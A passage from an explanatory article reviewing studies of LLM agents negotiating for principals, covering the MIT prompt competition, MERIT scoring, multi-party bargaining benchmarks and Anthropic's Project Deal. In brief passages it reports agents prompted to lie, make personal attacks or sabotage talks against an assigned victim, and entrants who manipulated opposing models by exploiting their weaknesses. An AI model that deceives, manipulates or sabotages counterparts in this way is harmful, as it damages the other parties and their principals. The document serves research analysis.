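One author then rated a random fifth of the prompts. Agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect. The published numbers match a version of this statistic that ignores any constant gap between raters, so GPT-4.5 could have scored every prompt 20 points higher than the author did without lowering the agreement. Such a gap wouldn't affect comparisons between prompts. A bigger concern is that the only human rater had worked on the study.

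These scores describe instructions, whereas toxicity classifiers score messages. The definitions given to GPT-4.5 also cover more than manner. Advice on leaving the counterpart satisfied counts as warmth, although satisfaction was also one of the outcomes. Advice on opening offers and on using one's alternatives counts as dominance, so a high dominance score could reflect a forceful style or just ordinary bargaining skill.

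### More deals on slightly worse terms

The researchers recorded whether the agents reached a deal and how much value each one claimed. For the job and rental negotiations, they also added up both sides' points to get the value created. They measured the counterpart's subjective value with a questionnaire designed for people, which asks how satisfied a negotiator is with the result, the process and the relationship.

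Warmer agents closed more deals. A rough calculation from the published payoffs suggests that agents scoring 50 points higher on warmth had a deal rate about 20 percentage points higher for the table and about 10 percentage points higher in each of the final scenarios. Dominance was not significantly related to the deal rate in the main results for any scenario.

The next table shows how much an agent's own payoff differed with a 50-point difference in each score. The surplus was $80 in the chair negotiation and about $100 in the table negotiation, and agents averaged 1,634 points in the job negotiation and 1,900 in the rental negotiation. "ns" marks differences that were not statistically significant.

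| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | −$1 (ns) | +$0.50 (ns) |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (ns) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points (ns) | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points (ns) | +10 points (ns) |

Warm agents earned more on average in every scenario, but only because they reached deals more often. The deals they made had slightly worse terms for them in three of the four scenarios. These worse terms are some evidence against TERMS-Bench's suggestion that agents concede too much to friendly messages, although the warm agents may have conceded more themselves. The paper's claim that dominant agents were especially good at claiming value is based mostly on the chair scenario.

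Warmth and dominance together explain no more than about 1% of the variation in payoffs between individual negotiations. They explain more of the differences between agents' average payoffs, because each agent played hundreds of negotiations and much of the noise averages out. By a rough calculation, the two scores explain about 10% of those differences in the price scenarios and about a quarter in the job and rental scenarios.

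### One result measured several times

Vaccaro and colleagues report that warmth was associated with better results on all the main measures, but most of these measures depend heavily on the deal rate.

Value created is the clearest case, because almost all of the range in agents' averages comes from how often they reached a deal. The paper attributes this range to differences in their ability to find mutually beneficial trades. When agents agreed on the terms of a job, their combined points were almost always close to 4,290, with a standard deviation of only 87. When they failed to agree, each side got 500 points, for a total of 1,000. The lowest deal rate in this scenario was 44%, so an agent with that rate should average 0.44 × 4,290 + 0.56 × 1,000, or about 2,448 points of value created. The lowest actual average was 2,457. The same calculation for the highest deal rate, 84%, gives 3,764,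 and the highest actual average was 3,772.

Satisfaction follows much the same pattern. Counterparts that reached a deal gave average scores of 5.6 or 5.7 in every scenario, with very little spread. Judging from the overall averages, those without a deal gave scores of roughly 2 to 3.5. Among completed deals, 50 extra points of warmth raised the counterpart's satisfaction by at most 0.02.

So the competition has good evidence that warm prompts went with more deals. The results for value created and satisfaction add little to that.

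### The other side gained more

In a further analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues included the warmth and dominance of both agents. An agent's warmth turned out to help its opponent more than itself:

| Scenario | Own gain from 50 more points of warmth | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Table | $6 | $13.50 |
| Chair | $3 | $4.50 |
| Job | 112 points | 149 points |
| Rental | 228 points | 325 points |

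This follows from the pattern above, since both sides benefit from an extra deal and the warm agent accepts slightly worse terms. Warmth was still useful to a principal that cared only about its own payoff, though one that wanted to beat its opponent would have had less reason to choose it.

Participants who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, for the second. They had just seen how their agents compared with everyone else's, which may have encouraged them to compete for a larger share.

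### Two sellers that asked for $150

The agent called The Art of the Deal scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt told it to lie, make personal attacks and win at all costs. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt described it as a therapist and told it to build rapport above all, but also to open with an extreme offer and use anything it learned to get "every drop of value".

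The paper includes a chair negotiation with each of them as the seller. A furniture store would buy the chair for $40 and sold similar ones for $120, so any price in between was better for both sides than dealing with the store.

The Art of the Deal, the seller, asked for $150, called the buyer's offers laughable and came down only to $140. The buyer offered $125, then $120, then left to buy from the store. The seller's rudeness may have made things worse, but its price was enough to prevent a deal. The store charged $120, so the buyer would have been right to refuse $140 even from a polite seller. The seller had also turned down $125, which would have given it more than the whole surplus.

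Therapist 2.0 also started at $150. It asked friendly questions, lowered its price in steps to $126 and added a small cushion. The buyer accepted. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, this buyer should have gone to the store too.

The buyer's mistake doesn't seem to have been rare. If every table deal had been at a price that suited both sides, the standard deviation of the payoffs from those deals could have been at most about $50. It was about $63, so some prices must have been well outside the zone of possible agreement. GPT-4o-mini could also bargain in the wrong direction. In another published example, a seller asked for $100 and the buyer countered with something closer to $120.

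Therapist 2.0 did well on all the main measures, and MIT Sloan credits its combination of warmth and dominance. The regressions don't support crediting the combination itself. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether warmth helped more in dominant agents and found no significant effect on deal rates or on agents' own payoffs.

### Did warmth cause the extra deals?

Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones, or told their agents to be flexible. One entrant's whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", and it scored 0 on both scales. The agent insisted on $200 for the chair, but its failure is not evidence about the effect of coldness. Therapist 2.0's prompt told it to make at least one creative non-monetary offer before walking away, which could save a deal whether or not the agent was warm.

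The transcript analysis has a similar problem. Warmer agents expressed thanks more often and asked more questions, and both behaviors were associated with more deals. But agents have reason to thank someone who has just made them a good offer, so some of the gratitude may be a result of the talks going well. Longer conversations were associated with failure, but the length could be either a cause or a result of the difficulty in agreeing, since agents whose positions are far apart keep talking.

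A fairly simple experiment could settle this. A researcher would take a few dozen of the prompts and write a warm and a cold version of each, leaving the advice about prices and concessions unchanged. If agents given the warm versions closed more deals, warmth would be the likely cause. If they also conceded more without being told to, the fixed-price test suggested earlier for angry sellers would show whether the wording mattered on its own.

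Even if the effect is real, it might not carry over to newer models. Warmth helped here because many negotiations failed (25% to 37% on average, depending on the scenario) and GPT-4o-mini gives up easily, as it did in TERMS-Bench. Most of the newer models in TERMS-Bench, like the flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiment, almost always reached a deal when one was possible. If the other side nearly always agrees, warmth can't raise the deal rate much and might only lead to slightly worse terms. In Anthropic's market for real owners, which used newer models, aggressive instructions had only weak effects.

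The parties' alternatives probably matter too. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes the MIT professor Jared Curhan, who co-wrote the study, as saying that warmth may count for less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Both sides in the chair scenario had a store to fall back on, so removing the buyer's store would be a simple way to test Curhan's suggestion.

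### The winner's preparation

Before bargaining, the overall winner, NegoMate, had GPT-4o-mini write a long analysis of its role, the ranking of its goals, the other side's likely priorities and when to walk away. NegoMate then summarised its opening stance, main arguments, planned concessions, target and bottom line, and kept all of this from its counterpart. It earned the most points in the job and rental scenarios, and came second for counterpart satisfaction and third for value created.

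Luck probably doesn't explain NegoMate's result, because it played 392 negotiations in each scenario and the rankings settled after about 200. It is harder to say how much the preparation contributed, because the prompt also gave other instructions, such as not to name the first price. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason at length before replying unless a prompt tells it to, so NegoMate had an advantage over agents without such an instruction. Many newer models reason before they answer by default, so the same prompt would probably help them less.

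The published example also has flaws. As the seller of the chair, NegoMate planned to accept no less than $100, although its real alternative was $40. It got $100, or 75% of the surplus. The buyer took back a concession, which people rarely do: it offered $80, then $100, then $90 and then $100 again. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior in GPT-4o-mini, which as a buyer dropped from $480 to $475 and $450 before going back to $480.

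Some entrants also did well by manipulating the opposing model instead of bargaining with it. Payoff scores don't distinguish between the two, because a dollar gained by exploiting a weakness in the software counts the same as a dollar gained by a well-judged offer. The problem is worse when every opponent runs on the same model, since an entrant can then exploit one weakness against all of them. The advantage could disappear against a person or a model without that weakness. To measure bargaining skill, a tournament should therefore use several underlying models and report payoffs with and without the cases of manipulation.

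### Whether the agents were satisfied

The satisfaction scores in the competition came from AI agents, so Vaccaro and colleagues checked how well a model's answers match people's. They took transcripts from a separate experiment in which people negotiated with other people or with AI, then filled in the same questionnaire. A model read each transcript and answered the questionnaire as if it were the person who had negotiated. Across 228 cases, the model's scores correlated with the people's own at 0.576, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in the people's scores.

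This is decent evidence that a model can estimate how a person felt about a negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that the competition's satisfaction scores probably reflect real psychological dynamics that would appear between people. That claim has much weaker support, because no human took part in the competition's negotiations or rated how satisfying they were. The conclusion that GPT-4o-mini was satisfied has weaker support still. Its answers show what it writes in response to the questionnaire, and the personality experiments found that a model's description of itself can be a poor guide to anything else.

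The correlation could also come largely from whether the negotiation ended in a deal, since people are presumably happier when it does and a model can easily detect that. The competition's satisfaction scores barely varied among completed deals, so the buyer that paid $126 for the chair probably reported about the same satisfaction as one that paid much less. A person who paid that much might be less satisfied after seeing the store's price. Recalculating the correlation using only the cases among the 228 that ended in a deal would show whether the model can distinguish good deals from bad ones.

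### A score fitted to human choices

MERIT, the measure that Oh and colleagues proposed in February 2026, starts from people's judgments instead. They showed 180 online workers pairs of negotiations between language models and asked which one was better. They then fitted a formula that scores the buyer:

MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio.

Consumer surplus is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power is the drop from the seller's opening price to the final price, divided by the gap between the opening price and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the item bought matches the item wanted, by comparing numerical representations of the two descriptions.

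Oh and colleagues chose the weights using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person becomes more likely to prefer one negotiation as its score rises relative to the other's. For a preferred negotiation and a rejected one, each picked at random, MERIT scores the preferred one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for profit alone and 50% for guessing. Some of that improvement comes from the choice of pairs, because the survey included trade-offs between similar items and profit alone doesn't reflect which item the buyer got.

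MERIT scores how well the buyer did from an onlooker's point of view, while the subjective value score from the MIT questionnaire measures the impression an agent left on the other side. MERIT has the better link to human judgment, but none of its three parts depends on the wording of the messages. A buyer that insulted the seller would get the same score as a polite one if the prices and the item were the same.

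The negotiation-power part also makes the score depend on the seller's opening price. Suppose the buyer pays 72 for the bicycle with limits of 60 and 100, and it is exactly the bicycle the buyer wanted. The consumer surplus is 0.70 and the acquisition ratio is 1. If the seller opened at 110, negotiation power is (110 − 72)/(110 − 60), or 0.76, and MERIT is about 2.48. If the seller opened at 140, they rise to 0.85 and about 2.56. The buyer gets the same bicycle at the same price in both cases, so comparing two buyers on MERIT is fair only if their sellers opened at the same price.

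## Bargaining among three or more parties

With two parties, the researcher can write each side's reservation value into the prompt, and any surplus one side doesn't get goes to the other. In Rubinstein's model, the parties' patience then determines a single price. Adding a third party makes the outcome much harder to predict, because two of the three can make a deal that excludes the other.

### No division is safe

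Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have 100 to divide, and any two of them can decide the division by majority. Ann and Ben agree to take 50 each, which leaves Cara with nothing. Cara can then offer Ben 60 and keep 40, which is better for both of them. Ann, who now has nothing, can offer Cara 50 and keep 50, and the counteroffers can go on forever.

A division is safe from rival offers only if every pair gets at least 100, since any pair can take 100 for itself. If the shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, then *a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must all be at least 100. Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 300, so the shares would have to total at least 150, but the players have only 100 to divide. Even an equal split fails, because two players with 33 each could take 50 each instead.

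In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by acting alone. In this game the core is empty, so no outcome is stable. In the two-party bicycle sale, the core contains every price from 60 to 100, so theorists have to choose among many stable outcomes.

A small change in the voting rule can greatly change the core. If all three players have to agree, every division of the 100 is in the core. If a majority is enough but has to include Ann, the only division in the core gives her everything, because Ann and Cara could agree to split any share Ben had, and Ann and Ben could do the same with any share of Cara's.

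The rule for who makes each offer can also be used to predict the split. Suppose the proposer is chosen at random each round, delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, and nobody's plan depends on earlier rounds. Each player can then expect an average of 33.3 from another round, so the proposer offers 33.3 to one of the others, keeps 66.7 and leaves the third with nothing. If Ann made all the offers, the same reasoning would give her the whole 100. Because the prediction changes with the rule, a tester who compares agents' results with either number is mostly measuring how closely they match the effects of a particular rule.

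Reservation values are also harder to determine. The least Ben should accept from Ann depends on what Cara would offer him, which can change with each message. If Ben accepts 40, a researcher can't call it a mistake without knowing what else he could have got. Reservation values are hard to determine for the same reason in an open market, such as the one Anthropic ran for real owners.

### Trading coloured chips

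In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three players trade chips rather than decide by majority vote. A game uses two, three or four colours, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, each player has a private value per chip, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00.

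The three players take turns, and each makes three proposals to trade some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players accept or refuse at the same time, without discussion, and if both accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade. Everyone can see all chip holdings and past proposals. At the end, each player receives the increase in the value of their chips, or zero if the value has fallen.

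The 216 human participants played in 72 groups, two games per group, and could earn their gains as a real-money bonus. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same 144 starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of a specially written Bayesian program. Both language models date from 2024, so the results are out of date as evidence about current models.

### The highest attainable total

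To score the groups, Qian and colleagues needed to know how much each set of chips could have yielded. They didn't look for an equilibrium, which would have been very hard to compute. Instead they used linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. The program chooses how many chips of each colour each player ends up with, so that the total value is as high as possible and

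- the number of chips of each colour stays the same;
- nobody ends up with less value than they started with;
- nobody holds a negative number of chips.

Take a game with green and red chips in which Ann, Ben and Cara value red at $0.90, $0.60 and $0.20:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | $14.00 | $11.00 | $7.00 | $32.00 |
| Value if Ann gets all the red chips | at least $27.00 | | | $42.00 |
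| Value at the permitted maximum | $22.50 | $11.00 | $7.00 | $40.50 |

Ann values red most, so the total would be highest if she had all 30 red chips. But she would need to give Ben and Cara at least 16 green chips to cover their losses, and she has only ten. Her best option is to give Cara four green chips for her ten red ones and Ben six green chips for five of his red ones. The highest attainable surplus is therefore $8.50.

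In this example, Ann gets the entire $8.50 surplus. If she instead traded seven green chips for Cara's ten red ones and three green chips for two of Ben's red ones, all three players would gain, but the surplus would drop to $7.60, or 89% of the maximum. A group can therefore score lower on this measure by sharing the gains more evenly.

The maximum is also calculated as if somebody knew all the private values. Qian and colleagues cite a classic theorem that no bargaining procedure with private values can guarantee both an efficient result and honest behaviour. A result below 100% of the maximum therefore doesn't prove that the agents bargained poorly.

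### Why a good offer often fails

The Bayesian program starts with the known distribution of values and makes the offer with the highest expected gain. It assumes that the other players accept any trade that benefits them. After each response, it discards the values that don't fit that response. For example, if Ben refuses to give ten red chips for nine green ones, his red chips must be worth at least $0.45 each to him.

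Suppose Ann makes the first offer and is deciding whether to give ten or nine green chips for ten red ones. She would gain $4.00 from trading ten and $4.50 from trading nine.

| Ann's offer for ten red chips | Chance that one opponent accepts | Expected gain, one opponent | Chance that at least one of two accepts | Expected gain, two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten green chips | 44% | $1.78 | 69% | $2.77 |
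| Nine green chips | 39% | $1.75 | 63% | $2.82 |

Ann does slightly better with the more generous offer when she has one opponent. With two opponents, she does better with the stingier offer because she only needs one of them to accept, although it still fails 37% of the time. A good strategy can therefore have a high refusal rate, and a third player gives the proposer a reason to ask for more.

### Similar totals from different trades

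This is the average surplus each group achieved, as a share of the maximum:

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o did about as well as people, but Gemini did clearly worse with three or four colours. With two colours, no difference between people and the artificial agents was statistically significant, including the Bayesian program's lead. A second prompt, which had the models write several proposals and then choose one, changed little.

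The groups' proposals differed much more than the totals. These are the averages for three colours:

| Proposer | Own gain, accepted offers | Own gain, refused offers | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

The Bayesian program asked for a lot and was often refused, but it earned about seven times as much as GPT-4o from each successful proposal. GPT-4o gave away nearly two chips for each one it received. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted its offers, so much of the gain went to whoever responded. People fell between the two, with offers that failed more often than GPT-4o's but less often than the program's.

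Gemini sometimes gave away too much. In the two-colour game, it lost an average of $0.31 per accepted proposal, although it was prompted to propose only profitable trades.

Qian and colleagues attribute the human offers to a fairness norm, since people tended to swap chips one for one. That may be right, but a selfish player also has a reason to make that offer. A red chip is worth $0.55 on average and a green one $0.50, so one for one is a natural guess at what a stranger might accept. When Qian and colleagues sorted participants' descriptions of their own strategies, they counted 112 that focused on profit and 56 on collaboration.

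A player with several partners can also accept a good trade too early. In one published game, a player accepted the first offer and ended up with chips worth $10.80. The next offer would have brought the total to $11.00, but the player no longer had the chips needed for it. The models made slightly more such mistakes than the other groups.

The biggest limitation is that every group consisted of a single kind of player. The Bayesian program assumes that others accept any profitable trade, which was always true in its own groups. People often turn down profitable but lopsided offers, as the ultimatum game shows, so the program might do much worse against them. GPT-4o's generosity reduced its own group's total gains only a little because another copy of GPT-4o received what it gave away. In a mixed group, those gains could go to another agent's principal. The experiment compares how well players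 trade within three kinds of group, but doesn't establish which agent a principal should send to trade with the other kinds.

### Six parties and a sports complex

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) presents an older and much more elaborate test, adapted from an exercise used in negotiation courses. Six parties, including the developer SportCo, an environmental league and neighbouring cities that want compensation, negotiate over a sports complex on a harbour. They have to settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

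Each party has a secret point value for every option, up to 100 in total, and a minimum score it needs from a deal. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including SportCo and the party that provides the budget. By the original count, 55 deals pass, and 12 of them meet every party's minimum. The agents speak in turn for 24 rounds, then SportCo proposes the final deal.

Unlike the majority game, this one has a stable outcome in theory. It is the deal SportCo likes most among those that pass, because any rival deal would need SportCo's consent. Abdelnabi and colleagues mainly counted how often SportCo's final proposal passed, and didn't use the stable deal as a benchmark. With GPT-4 and its best prompt, the proposal passed in 81% of games and satisfied all six parties in 33%.

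The success rate depended heavily on the prompt. One version told the agents to calculate their scores for earlier deals, infer what the others wanted, list three candidate deals, choose one and plan ahead. GPT-4 succeeded 15% of the time with this prompt, less than the much weaker GPT-3.5's 20%. When the prompt left out the score calculation and the list of candidates, GPT-4 succeeded 81% of the time. Abdelnabi and colleagues then used GPT-4's best prompt to test the open models and Gemini Pro, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

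### Greed and sabotage

In other versions, some agents had instructions to be greedy, or to sabotage the talks by isolating one of the parties. The saboteur either chose its target or had one assigned.

| GPT-4 agents | Final deal passed |
|---|---|
| All willing to compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions on the project | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
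| Greedy SportCo | 27% |
| Saboteur that chooses its victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

With about 20 games per version, only the drop to 27% is clearly larger than chance variation. The two sabotage results are also hard to interpret because a deal in those games had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas normally it could leave out any party that had no veto. Fewer deals met the stricter condition. When Abdelnabi and colleagues raised the minimum scores so that only 30 deals passed, success fell to 65% without any saboteur, so the stricter rule alone might explain most of the drop in the sabotage games.

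When a saboteur was assigned a victim, the victim got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked better when the saboteur wanted the same things as SportCo and the funder, which held the vetoes, because the saboteur could then help form a coalition against the victim. When the saboteur's proposals went against the majority, the other agents tended to side with the majority. The pass rate doesn't show how much the victim lost, because a deal passes whether the victim barely reaches its minimum or gets far more.

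### The same result without any talks

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with ten models and found that the negotiation may not have mattered. They had SportCo's agent propose a final deal in a single call to the model, without hearing from the other parties. With GPT-4o mini, this approach succeeded in nine games out of ten, compared with eight out of ten with the full negotiation.

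This is possible because the instructions name the parties and describe the disputes, including the environmental league's complaint about dolphins and sea lions. An agent can guess that the league will oppose permanent damage and that the other cities will want money. The other parties also couldn't refuse a deal that met their minimums, because the software voted on their behalf. They couldn't hold out for more or switch to another coalition, which is much of what makes bargaining among several parties difficult.

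García and colleagues conclude that the game mostly measures whether a model can infer a compromise and follow the required format. Small models had serious trouble with the format. Four of them often failed to mark their private notes correctly, so the software passed private text to the other parties in 39% to 67% of cases.

Talking may still have helped to satisfy the last party. The full negotiations with Qwen 2.5 32B satisfied all six parties in three of ten games, while the same model working alone never did. This is only weak evidence, because there were just ten games and the model working alone always produced the same deal.

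Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and Rosenthal (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* later tested more models on an extended version of the benchmark. They found that the benchmark is complex but that its comparisons between models are ambiguous. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, used a different task, in which three agents had to agree on a fair allocation. Only 4.2% of attempts succeeded, and they treat the results as unusable. In the same project, agents bargaining in pairs under a structured protocol always reached a deal.

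### Measures for many parties

A researcher can interpret a party's own payoff the same way with six parties as with two, as long as they compare it with what the party would get without a deal. But roles matter more with six parties. SportCo has a veto and makes the final proposal, so researchers can't learn much about a model from its average payoff unless it has played every role.

Total surplus can also be used as a measure with three or more parties, and the linear program gives its upper bound. As the chip example showed, a high total can go entirely to one player, so researchers should report each player's gain alongside the total.

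The Pareto frontier is much less useful with six parties, because nearly every change to a deal hurts somebody, so few deals are strictly worse than another. García and colleagues found that 705 of the 720 deals would be on the frontier if the scoring ignored the minimums. With the minimums, and after they fixed a bug in the original count, 77 deals passed and 62 of those were on the frontier. They infer that a deal that passes leaves nothing to improve. But the average score per party still ranged from 51.5 to 69.8 across those deals, and in one of the other games only 34 of the 89 passing deals were on the frontier.

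Deal rates are ambiguous with three or more parties because a deal can succeed without including everyone. Over the same ten games, GPT-4o mini's deal rate was 80% counting deals with at least five parties and 0% counting only deals with all six.

To measure inequality, García and colleagues added the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one party gets everything. It also fails to show whether a party has been excluded. If five parties score 60 and the sixth scores 20, the total is 320 and the Gini coefficient is about 0.10. Scores of 39, 45, 50, 56, 62 and 68 give the same total and almost the same coefficient, although no party is far behind the rest. The simplest solution is to publish each party's score and how often it falls below that party's minimum.

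Researchers can also test whether agents' agreements would survive a better offer. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies which groups agents form and how stable those groups are across 2,400 episodes with three model architectures. A prompt that led the agents through five steps for evaluating a coalition made the groups significantly more stable. In the majority game, however, stability can't be the standard for good play, because somebody can always make a better offer.

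The majority game's symmetry does provide one useful benchmark. If three copies of a model divide 100 and the researcher shuffles their names and speaking order, each name should be left out of about 30 of 90 two-party deals. If the last speaker is left out of 60, speaking order is probably affecting who gets a deal. The researcher could then have the excluded agent offer one of the others 10 more than it has been promised, and record how often that agent switches.

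## Agents trading for real owners at Anthropic

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the payoffs and told the players what they were. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets in which agents traded things that people really owned, so the payoffs depended on what those people wanted. *Project Deal* (2026) covers a week of buying and selling in December 2025, and *Project Swap* (2026) covers an exchange of books. In both cases Anthropic tested its own models on its own employees. It also has a commercial interest in one of the main findings, that a stronger model gets its owner better deals, because it sells stronger models.

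### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees at the San Francisco office volunteered for Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for the agent. Everyone had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

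The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They got turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language without a fixed protocol and never checked back with their owners. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

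Anthropic ran three other copies of the market at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after they answered a survey about the results.

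### Comparing each owner with themselves

Comparing Opus users with Haiku users would be noisy, because people differ a lot in what they have to sell. Suppose Ann lists ten popular items and Ben lists a few old cables. Ann's agent would close eight deals using Opus or six using Haiku, and Ben's would close three using Opus or one using Haiku. If Ann is randomly assigned Haiku and Ben is assigned Opus, a tester who runs only one market sees six deals for Haiku and three for Opus, and wrongly concludes that Haiku is better. If the tester runs a second market with the assignments reversed, they can compare each owner's results under both models and see that each made two more deals using Opus.

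This comparison cancels out whatever stays the same between markets, such as the goods, the owner's minimum prices and the instructions. Random assignment still matters because it put both models in each market. If everyone had used Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, any difference could have come from a chance event in one of them. Owners who drew the same model twice add nothing to the estimate.

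By this method, Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users (p = 0.001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the models were equally good). This is a big difference, since the average person in the real market made about 5.4 purchases and sales combined.

Giving everyone Opus might not get everyone two more deals, because an Opus agent may have closed a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have got. The real market, where every agent used Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. This comparison is rough because one of those three was also all Opus, but it shows no sign that stronger agents made the whole market trade more.

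### The price of the same bicycle

Anthropic compared prices for the same item. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other, and got $3.64 more for them on average. In a regression on all 782 sales in the four markets, which also controlled for the buyer's model, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are sizeable given the mean price of $20.05 and the median of $12.

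Only items that sold have a price, and the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. A seller who finds a more eager buyer gets a higher price without bargaining any better. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The asking prices differed by $20, which is two thirds of the $30 difference in the final prices.

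Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably in part because the two averages cover different items.

In the most striking example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The buyer, Rowan, had told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When Opus asked for $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. The agent had also advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, so every seller could see the budget before the bargaining started.

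### Instructions to bargain hard

The participants chose how their agents would bargain. One wanted his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers, and another told his to lowball at first. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers in that group got about $6 more per sale, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for asking price.

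The table sets these estimates beside those for the model. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to 18.1) |
| Price as seller | +$2.68 ($0.26 to $5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.75 to $2.65) |
| Price as buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.43 to −$0.47) | +$0.56 (−$3.33 to $4.45) |

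(Anthropic gives the $0.95 in dollars but describes the outcome as a fraction of the gap between asking and minimum price, so its unit is uncertain.)

None of the effects of aggressive instructions is statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that they are small. This experiment could easily have missed a saving to buyers of $3 per purchase, which is more than the estimated saving from Opus. The estimated effects of aggression and Opus on the chance of a sale are nearly the same, and neither is significant. People also chose whether to ask for aggression, so those who did may have differed from the others in what they owned or how much they cared about the money.

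Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. The MIT competition, where warm prompts were associated with more deals, also suggests that instructions matter. Such a comparison depends on how much the models differ and how much the instructions differ. Haiku and Opus were Anthropic's smallest and strongest models, while a line about lowballing may change a prompt very little.

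### Whether the owners noticed

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated how fair the deals were, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant a fair deal. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage.

The fairness scale may be unable to detect an advantage for Opus agents. It ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent that got unfairly good deals in both roles would push the ratings towards one end when it sold and towards the other when it bought, so its average could still be about 4. Separate averages for purchases and sales would avoid the problem.

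Anthropic also asked people to rank their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

With only 28 people, though, at least 20 would have had to agree for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people in general would prefer the Opus result, a test of this size would fail to detect that about half the time. Opus users rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale. This difference was not significant, but the data are also consistent with a true difference of half a point. The survey therefore can't distinguish well between nobody noticing a difference and a clear majority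 seeing that they had done better with Opus.

Some owners may also have noticed the prices but cared more about something else. At about $2.50 per deal and 5.4 deals per person, the price advantage was roughly $14 over the week. Someone whose agent found a book they had been meaning to read could reasonably prefer that to better prices.

### Mistakes about what the owner wants

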